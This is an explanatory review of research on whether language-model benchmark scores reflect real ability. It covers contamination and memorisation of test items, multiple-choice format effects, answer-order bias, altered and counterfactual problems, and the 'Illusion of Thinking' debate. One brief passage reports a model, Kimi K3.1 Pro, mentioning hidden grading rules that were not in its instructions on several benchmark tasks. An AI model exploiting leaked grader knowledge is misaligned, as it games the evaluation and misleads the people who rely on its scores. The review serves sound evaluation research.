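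To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on text that included ten test sets. They reliably detected the sets that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They then tested four popular open models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. But the method misses questions that a model saw in a different order or scattered across many websites, as MMLU's questions were before students collected them. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

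A third approach uses the training cutoff, the date of the latest text in a model's training data. If a model does much better on items published before that date than on later ones, it may have memorised the earlier items. Zhao and colleagues cite LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming contest problems and has shown that some models, including one from DeepSeek, score lower on later problems. The researchers who tested o1 on medical diagnosis also made this kind of comparison. It can mislead if the newer items are harder or closely resemble old ones. It can't be used with current models on MMLU, because all the questions are older than the models.

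Another option is to give the same test to models with different training cutoffs, as *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) does with questions about companies' annual reports. But models with later cutoffs may do better simply because they are better models.

### GSM1k, a new test matched to an old one

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new word problems without AI help, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. Reviewers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem for which a reviewer's answer differed from the original. The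 final test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which the team kept private.

GSM8K and the newer GSM1k seem to be equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the GSM1k problems may even be slightly easier. Two older models that had never seen GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

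Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, with consistent drops across Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which points to memorisation. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both tests. Even the worst affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of the problems right.

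The leading models' results don't prove that their training data excluded the test questions. A model that can already solve 95% of such problems has at most five points to gain from remembering them. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger models had learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test questions only for its largest model.

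### MMLU-CF, a new version of MMLU

Zhao and colleagues built MMLU-CF ("contamination-free") from 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites. They reworded the questions and shuffled the options. In about half the questions, they also replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both sets, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. If models start to score higher on the public set than on the private one, that will be a sign of contamination.

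| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF, private set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | 16.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 58.2% | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | 11.3 |

The drops are much larger than those on GSM1k, but they are weaker evidence of contamination because the new questions are harder. Zhao and colleagues wanted a more difficult test, so they had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9 and chose mostly questions around level 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4. The new option also makes a question harder when it replaces the right answer, because the model then has to rule out the other three.

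If Gemma 2's drop of 11.3 points came entirely from the harder test, contamination could explain about seven points of Qwen2's drop. This figure is rough because the changes may not have affected every model equally. MMLU-CF may also be contaminated. Its questions came from public websites, so models may have trained on the originals, and Yang and colleagues showed that learning one version of a question helps a model answer another.

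### Measurements on current models

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent Chinese base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash answered an MMLU algebra question and then produced the next three in order, with their options and correct answers. Two models reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling "examble".

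The team counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options and the correct answer.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU items leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MMLU-Pro items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
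| HumanEval (programming) items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when its leaked items count as wrong. That adjustment is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly (17.2/19.9), compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Either it can solve most such problems without remembering them, or it had also memorised many of the apparently unleaked items, undetected by the test. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no leaked items does not prove that the training data were clean.

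They also looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden grading rules. While working on 9 of the 63 tasks, it mentioned rules that were not in its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one task. Another model counted these cases, and some of the rules may have been lucky guesses.

### How much of MMLU's rise memorisation could explain

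Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the items and always gets those right, and answers the rest with its true accuracy *c*. Its observed score is then *s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. The share it would need to have memorised to raise its score from *c* to *s* is therefore *m* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. If GPT-4 were no more capable than GPT-3, it would have needed to memorise (0.864 − 0.439)/(1 − 0.439) ≈ 76% of the questions, or roughly 10,700, to reach that score. The table shows GPT-4's true accuracy if it had memorised smaller shares.

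| Share memorised | Where the figure comes from | True accuracy | Points due to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4 | 86.3% | 0.1 |
| 6.9% | Items leaked by ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.4% | 1.0 |
| 13.8% | Questions flagged by Reddy | 84.2% | 2.2 |
| 16% | Contamination reported for Llama 2 | 83.8% | 2.6 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| 76% | Needed to explain the whole rise | 43.9% | 42.5 |

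Even if GPT-4 had memorised half the test, most of its lead over GPT-3 would remain. Memorising 16% of the test, the highest published figure in the table, would account for less than three points of its score.

The formula assumes that memorised items are as hard as the others. If GPT-4 had memorised only questions it would otherwise have missed, each one would add a full mark, but memorisation would still explain the whole rise only if it covered 42.5% of the test. The formula also assumes that the model answers every memorised item correctly, but Singh's results suggest that mere exposure helps much less. The true figure could be higher because the formula leaves out the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found, in which training on some of a benchmark's questions can improve performance on the rest.

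MMLU-CF gives a rough limit on the effect of having seen the questions, without relying on the formula. GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.4% on its private questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and would probably have done worse on this harder test, so at least 26 of the roughly 43 points between the two models on MMLU should remain on the private questions. General practice with exam questions could still account for some of that remaining gap.

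Memorisation can produce small gaps between models much more easily. If two models both have a true accuracy of 85% and one has memorised 10% of the questions, that model will score 86.5% and appear better. Chance aside, memorisation would account for all of o3's 1.1-point lead over o1 if o3 had memorised 13% of the test and o1 none of it. If o3 would otherwise have missed every question it memorised, memorising about 155 would be enough.

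Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.3 points higher than Llama 3 70B on MMLU, but 0.1 points lower on the private questions of MMLU-CF. Contamination is only one possible explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also changed the answer options, which may have hurt the newer model more.

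## How much of the score depends on the multiple-choice format

Every MMLU question lists the correct answer alongside three wrong ones. A model can use these options to find an answer it could not have produced without them, even if it has never seen the question. In some experiments, removing the options lowered scores by 30 points or more. Changing their order has a much smaller effect, and now very little for leading models.

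### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the difference between open and multiple-choice questions. In an open question, the model receives only the question, and its response is right if it belongs to the set of correct answers, which can be worded in countless ways. In a multiple-choice question, the model also receives one correct answer and several wrong ones, and only has to tell them apart.

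Suppose a model knows that heating a sealed tank raises the pressure but doesn't know by how much. On the tank question, it can rule out "It halves" and "It stays the same". If it then guesses between "It doubles" and "It quadruples", it will be right half the time. In general, a model that rules out *r* of *k* options and guesses among the rest has a 1/(*k* − *r*) chance of being right. On 100 questions like the tank question, the model would score about 50% without knowing any of the answers, and the usual correction for guessing would lower that only to 33%. If the tank question came without options, the model could say only that the pressure rises.

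Elimination takes some knowledge of physics, but the format can also help in ways that take no knowledge of the subject. The right option may stand out, as it did in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a simple decision tree that got almost 80% on that test without using the questions. A model may also favour a particular letter or position regardless of the option's content, which can raise or lower its score.

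Chatbot users rarely supply answer options. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

### The order and labels of the options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of a model that keeps choosing the same letter. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It chose A when A was "heat", and it still chose A when the options were reordered and A became "electrical", "solar" or "light". An evaluator who used only the first order would have marked its answer correct.

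Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences across 20 models. They moved all of MMLU's right answers to the same letter and measured how scores changed. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, did the same with 11 open models.

| Model | Study | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
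|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Zheng and colleagues | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zheng and colleagues | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Yi-34B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

These swings come from putting every right answer at the same letter. When the right answers are spread over all four letters, as in a real exam, a preference for one letter gains marks on some questions and loses them on others. GPT-3.5's four scores average 67.2%, the same as its score in the original order, and LLaMA-30B's average 53.4%, close to its original 53.1%. The preference therefore has little effect on the total score, even though it determines many individual answers.

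GPT-3.5's preference was mostly for the letters themselves. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the model's performance varied with whether the right answer was at A, B, C or D, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. This fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, but was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that the first option might be labelled C. Some other models favoured certain positions. Using numbers or lower-case letters as labels changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and asking it to think step by step did not remove the preference.

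Shuffling the answer options changes almost nothing but a question's format. But Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* that it lowered the score of every model they tested. If a bias towards certain letters were the only cause, some scores should have risen. The models may have memorised the original order. As Alzahrani and colleagues point out, shuffling also spoils options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B", which makes a few questions confusing.

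The order of the answer options affects later leading models much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports 2026 experiments that included shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Leading models changed their answers to between 0.5% and 6.2% of the questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by no more than two percentage points. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

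Part of this steadiness may come from easy questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that the order of the options matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. It also describes a 2026 study by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a position preference only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. A model that answers nearly every question correctly has few chances to show a preference, so the effect could return on harder tests.

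Small models are still sensitive to the order of the options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options in 20-option questions changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and 11.0% of those from Google's Gemma 4 12B. Rearranging only the options that the models had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's. A preference for certain letters can't explain these changes, because the plausible options kept their letters and positions.

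### Changes in leaderboard rank

A change that barely affects one model's score can still alter a ranking if it affects other models more. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to MMLU moved some of the 11 models they tested by up to eight places in the ranking. The changes included replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, putting every right answer at B, and scoring the text of each option separately.

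The researchers also shuffled the answer options in three subjects, after checking by hand that the questions would still make sense. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, fell from third place to ninth, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose from joint ninth to fifth. The top two models kept their places. The three subjects contain only about 300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly three points, so some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. Rewording the prompt, for example by ending it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed the ranking.

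All 11 models were open models of the Llama 2 generation, and the usual scoring rule compared the probabilities they gave to the four answer letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared that rule with reading the model's written answer. *Bits or permutations?* reported that when the two disagreed, the written answers were more stable under reordering. Since evaluators now usually read the written answer, the eight-place shifts probably overstate the problem for current rankings. But higher scores don't guarantee stable answers. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tried several ways of asking MMLU questions and found that accuracy and sensitivity to order often changed independently of each other.

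### Answering without the question

If the options contain clues, a model should be able to beat chance without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed that several open models could. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. Tested on items left out of its training, it scored 39% on MMLU (chance is 25%) and 41% on MMLU-Pro (chance is 10%).

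MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU to make guessing harder, but those options contain more clues to the correct answer. A model trained to answer from the options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. After correction for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing 19% and 34% of the answers. Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrong options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro, which a trained model can apparently distinguish from the original answers. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so an ordinary model doesn't necessarily use all the clues.

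Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. Six of the models for which they give exact MMLU figures scored between 39% and 49%. Letting the models reason first improved their options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning first helped more often when the models could also see the question.

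The models' written reasoning suggests that they often inferred the missing question from the answer options. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When models guessed at an MMLU question, their guess matched the original in 77% of the cases where they picked the right option, but only 13% of the cases where they picked a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that inferring the question takes real knowledge, and that students with partial knowledge do the same. They could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the questions.

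Some clues were much more superficial. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini picked the right answer, the car engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", Gemini no longer found the answer from the options.

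Removing the question shows how much the answer options give away, but not whether a model would ignore the question if it could see it. On MMLU, all the models did far better with the question than without it. A model that scores 49% from the options alone may know many of the same answers without relying on clues in the options, so the result doesn't mean that half of a normal score comes from those clues.

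### Asking without the options

The more direct test is to ask the same question with and without its options. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, using questions that a program could grade in both forms. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was usually larger for reasoning models.

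OpenAI's o3 scored highest without options, at 77.3%, so its score with options could be at most 23 points higher. If it had guessed blindly among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have scored about 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, which is more than such guessing would explain.

Strict grading could account for part of this gap. Options show how a number should be rounded or what form an answer should take, and a free answer in the wrong form may be marked wrong. Raman and colleagues examined cases where reasoning models succeeded only with options. In about 23% of these, the model had simply picked the option closest to its own result. In the rest, the options had helped in some other way, for example by letting the model test each one.

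The timing of the reasoning also mattered. When ordinary models worked through the question before seeing the options and then had to pick a letter immediately, their scores were a good guide to how well they answered without options. Reasoning models are hard to test this way because they start reasoning again when they see the options.

Many MMLU answers are phrases rather than numbers, so a simple program can't grade them. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. They tested it on 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that human graders considered specific enough to have one right answer. Recent matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

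Hard problems from MATH allowed a more exact check, because a program can verify the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, answer matching by a very small model agreed with the program at 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed at only 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose the right option for problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

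On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by over 20% without answer options, and the best of 17 models got 60%. Removing the options also changed some rankings on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably and some small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Both tests had looked closer to saturation in their multiple-choice form.

Removing the options makes a question harder without changing its content. Scores fall as a result, and critics call the difference inflation because users need models to produce answers. A defender can reply that a lower score on a harder task doesn't make the original score wrong, as long as nobody presents the original score as the share of questions the model could answer without options. The evidence also covers only some kinds of question. Chandak and colleagues filtered out unsuitable questions, which removed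 more than half of their initial data and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions.

### "None of the other answers"

Another way to keep models from relying on familiar answers is to replace the right option with "None of the other answers", which is then correct but unrelated to the subject. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private Spanish university-entrance exam. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam.

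Bedi, Jiang and colleagues published a medical version in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams, and a clinician checked each one after the change. All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Test | Model | Reasoning model? | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
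|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 66% | 9% | 57 |
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | No | 84% | 58% | 26 |
| MMLU | o3-mini | Yes | 89% | 65% | 24 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Yes | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |
| MedQA | o3-mini | Yes | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |

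The other three MedQA models, none of them reasoning models, lost between 26 and 37 points. Both teams conclude that models rely heavily on recall or familiar patterns. Bedi and colleagues argue that the changed questions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score.

Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" also makes the questions harder. A model can answer the original question by finding one option that is better than the rest, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to reject all three other options. If it correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). The drops in score therefore reflect both reliance on familiar answers and the difficulty of the new task.

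GPT-3.5's 9% on MMLU is far below the 25% it would get by guessing. It must have avoided the new option, "none of the above", perhaps because that option is usually wrong in the exams it learned from. This is a weakness, but we can't tell much from it about whether the model understood the original question.

Some of the new answers may also be wrong. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and when that step is removed from the options, the second best may be a reasonable choice. Bedi and colleagues kept only the 68 questions for which the clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Sánchez Salido and colleagues changed MMLU automatically and excluded incompatible questions with a text search, which can't detect this problem. The medical result therefore has a more reliable answer key, but it comes from far fewer questions and is imprecise. DeepSeek-R1's loss could plausibly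 be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

Raman and colleagues used a fairer version in which every question had a "none" option, but on four-option tests "none" was the correct answer to only a quarter of the questions. With this version, most models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points in a test where they reasoned before seeing the options. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" on 58% of the questions where it was correct and rarely chose it otherwise. This suggests that the model had trouble rejecting all the other options but had no general bias toward the word "none".

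In both substitution studies, the reasoning models' scores fell less than those of most other models. On MMLU, though, o3-mini's score fell by almost the same amount as GPT-4o's. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not ask ordinary models to write out their reasoning, so the MMLU comparison may reflect how the models answered as well as what they could do.

### Medical questions with altered options or missing images

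In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft made a wider set of changes to medical questions that come with scans or photographs. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o. When they removed the images from 743 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Many of the *JAMA* questions apparently don't need the image, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read scans.

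Gu and colleagues next tested models on 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% with images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is safer for a doctor relying on it.

Shuffling the answer options changes only the format of a question. After shuffling, GPT-5's score without images fell by 5.7 points, or ten of the 175 questions, while its score with images rose by 4.6 points. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts like the rise may be chance, and the standard error on 175 questions is about 3.6 points.

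They then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level of guessing. Memorising the right answers should have kept the score up, so the earlier score must have depended at least partly on the original set of options. With images, the same change raised the score to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Changing only the wrong options can therefore shift a score by more than 20 points.

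The last change put a new image into 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became right. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see these drops as evidence that models associate familiar images with answers, but concede that the new images may be harder to read. The change also goes beyond format, because it gives each question a different answer. GPT-5 still chose the new answer about half the time, far more often than it would have by guessing.

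### How far the format affects scores, rankings and progress

The format matters most when people read a score as the share of questions a model could answer without seeing the options. A model that scores 90% on a multiple-choice test may get far fewer questions right without them, and the size of the drop depends on the subject and the grading. No one can reliably convert one score into the other for MMLU as a whole, because many of its questions make no sense without their options.

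Rankings are more reliable when the gaps between scores are large. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the top two models kept their places, but models with similar scores changed order. Answer matching also reordered some newer models, so a lead of a few points on a multiple-choice test doesn't show which model would give better free-form answers.

The format cannot explain most of MMLU's rise. Suppose that on questions they couldn't answer without seeing the options, GPT-3 picked at random and GPT-4 picked correctly 49% of the time, the best options-only result that Balepur and colleagues report as an exact figure. If *k* is the share of questions GPT-4 could answer without the options, its score of 86.4% equals *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.49, so *k* is about 73%. For GPT-3 the share is 25%, which leaves a rise of 48 points. This calculation is rough because the 49% includes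 questions that a model could have answered anyway.

Progress since then is harder to judge from multiple-choice scores. Leading models have become less sensitive to the order of the options, and reasoning models do better when the familiar answer is removed. But they are also better at using the options, so part of their gain on these tests may come from checking and eliminating answers. Gu and colleagues still found that newer models generally did modestly better on their stricter tests.

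## Whether performance survives changed and new problems

If a model reasons, it should perform well on slightly changed problems and on problems that nobody has solved. Older models often failed when researchers altered a familiar problem, and newer ones seem to fail less often. In 2026, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Yet the leading models still make mistakes on questions that take most people about a minute.

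### Changed names, numbers and facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could solve altered versions of GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The Apple team turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 problems required the same steps as the originals, unlike those in GSM1k, which people wrote from scratch.

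Most models scored lower on the altered problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some small open models lost several percentage points, but GPT-4o lost less than one. The smaller losses are weak evidence because, with only 100 original problems, they could be due to chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Adding an irrelevant fact lowered scores much more. Suppose a shop sells 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, and three of Tuesday's apples are small. The shop sold 36 apples, but a model may subtract the small ones and answer 33. On such problems, Phi-3-mini's score fell by about 66 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 32. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17.5 points, from 94.9% to 77.4%.

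Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying the kinds of steps found in their training data rather than reasoning logically. That explanation fits Phi-3-mini better than o1-preview, which still solved more than three-quarters of the problems. The test also can't distinguish a model that can't identify the relevant facts from one that assumes every fact in a school problem is relevant, as pupils may also assume.

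### Changed rules

Changing the rules of a task is a stricter test, because it makes the familiar answer wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 46 + 35 is 81. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, 6 + 5 is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 82. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt the method, while one that has only memorized many ordinary sums will tend to answer 81.

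Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other models 11 tasks with counterfactual rules, including base-9 addition and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood each new rule. GPT-4 usually beat chance under the new rules but did clearly worse than under the familiar ones. It seemed to have learned methods that were partly general and partly tied to the usual version of each task.

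Reasoning models still sometimes answer the usual version of a question instead of the one they were asked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, but few of the questions contained an altered puzzle or a false premise, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail on such questions. When researchers altered medical exam questions, reasoning models' scores fell less than those of most other models.

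*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026) tested models on invented languages designed so that the models' usual habits would lead to errors. The title refers to a phrase that critics use for the view that language models only recombine familiar patterns of words. The models received descriptions of languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, but no examples of correct output. The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without a chain of thought. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule.

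One experiment used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. The researchers asked the model for an ordinary English story, then for an English story after showing it a list of the rare pairs, and then for a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models only echoed the prompt, the last two requests should have produced similar text. The table shows the share of letter pairs in the median story that came from the list.

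| Model | Ordinary story | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

These models used the letter pairs heavily only when instructed to, though just showing the models the list still had a small effect on every one. Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, hardly used the pairs even when instructed to.

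In another task, models had to pair each verb with a second one. When the rule required unrelated verbs, the pairs were less alike in meaning, as intended. The hardest task was a translation in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models still matched the answer key exactly, although others did no better than random strings. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

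The results are evidence against the view that models only follow surface patterns, but they don't show how well models reason. The researchers mostly measured whether outputs moved in the right direction, and a story can do that while breaking the rule in many places. They describe the result as an existence proof of abstraction and explicitly not as evidence of "reasoning". GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failures are weak evidence about what leading models can do.

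### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that reasoning models break down on harder problems came from another Apple team. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
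- **Checker jumping:** swap two rows of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River crossing:** take pairs of people across a river in a small boat, while obeying rules about who may be left together.
- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote much less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. They concluded that long chains of thought raise the difficulty at which models fail but do not remove the underlying limit.

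*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the test's design caused much of the collapse. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. That is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, which is more than some models could write in one answer. Some of the river crossings had no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three under the rules, but the scoring still counted the models as wrong. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

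Lawsen's reply also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. A long Tower of Hanoi solution repeats one simple rule, but a single wrong move spoils it. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it will complete the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.99% per move |
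|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | 4% |

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would therefore appear to collapse somewhere between 7 and 12 disks, even though its grasp of the puzzle had not changed.

Neither objection explains all of the results. Models failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about ten disks, whose solutions would have fitted within the limits. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method in the prompt barely helped. Some models that could list dozens of correct Tower of Hanoi moves failed a river crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11, perhaps because they had seen many more worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi. Familiarity may also explain the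 results of Lawsen's test, because many textbooks include programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi.

The Apple study is good evidence that 2025 models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but poor evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. Later models have produced correct arguments far longer than any of these puzzle solutions.

### Problems with no published answer

A problem that nobody has solved is the clearest test of whether a model can go beyond what it has read. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade.

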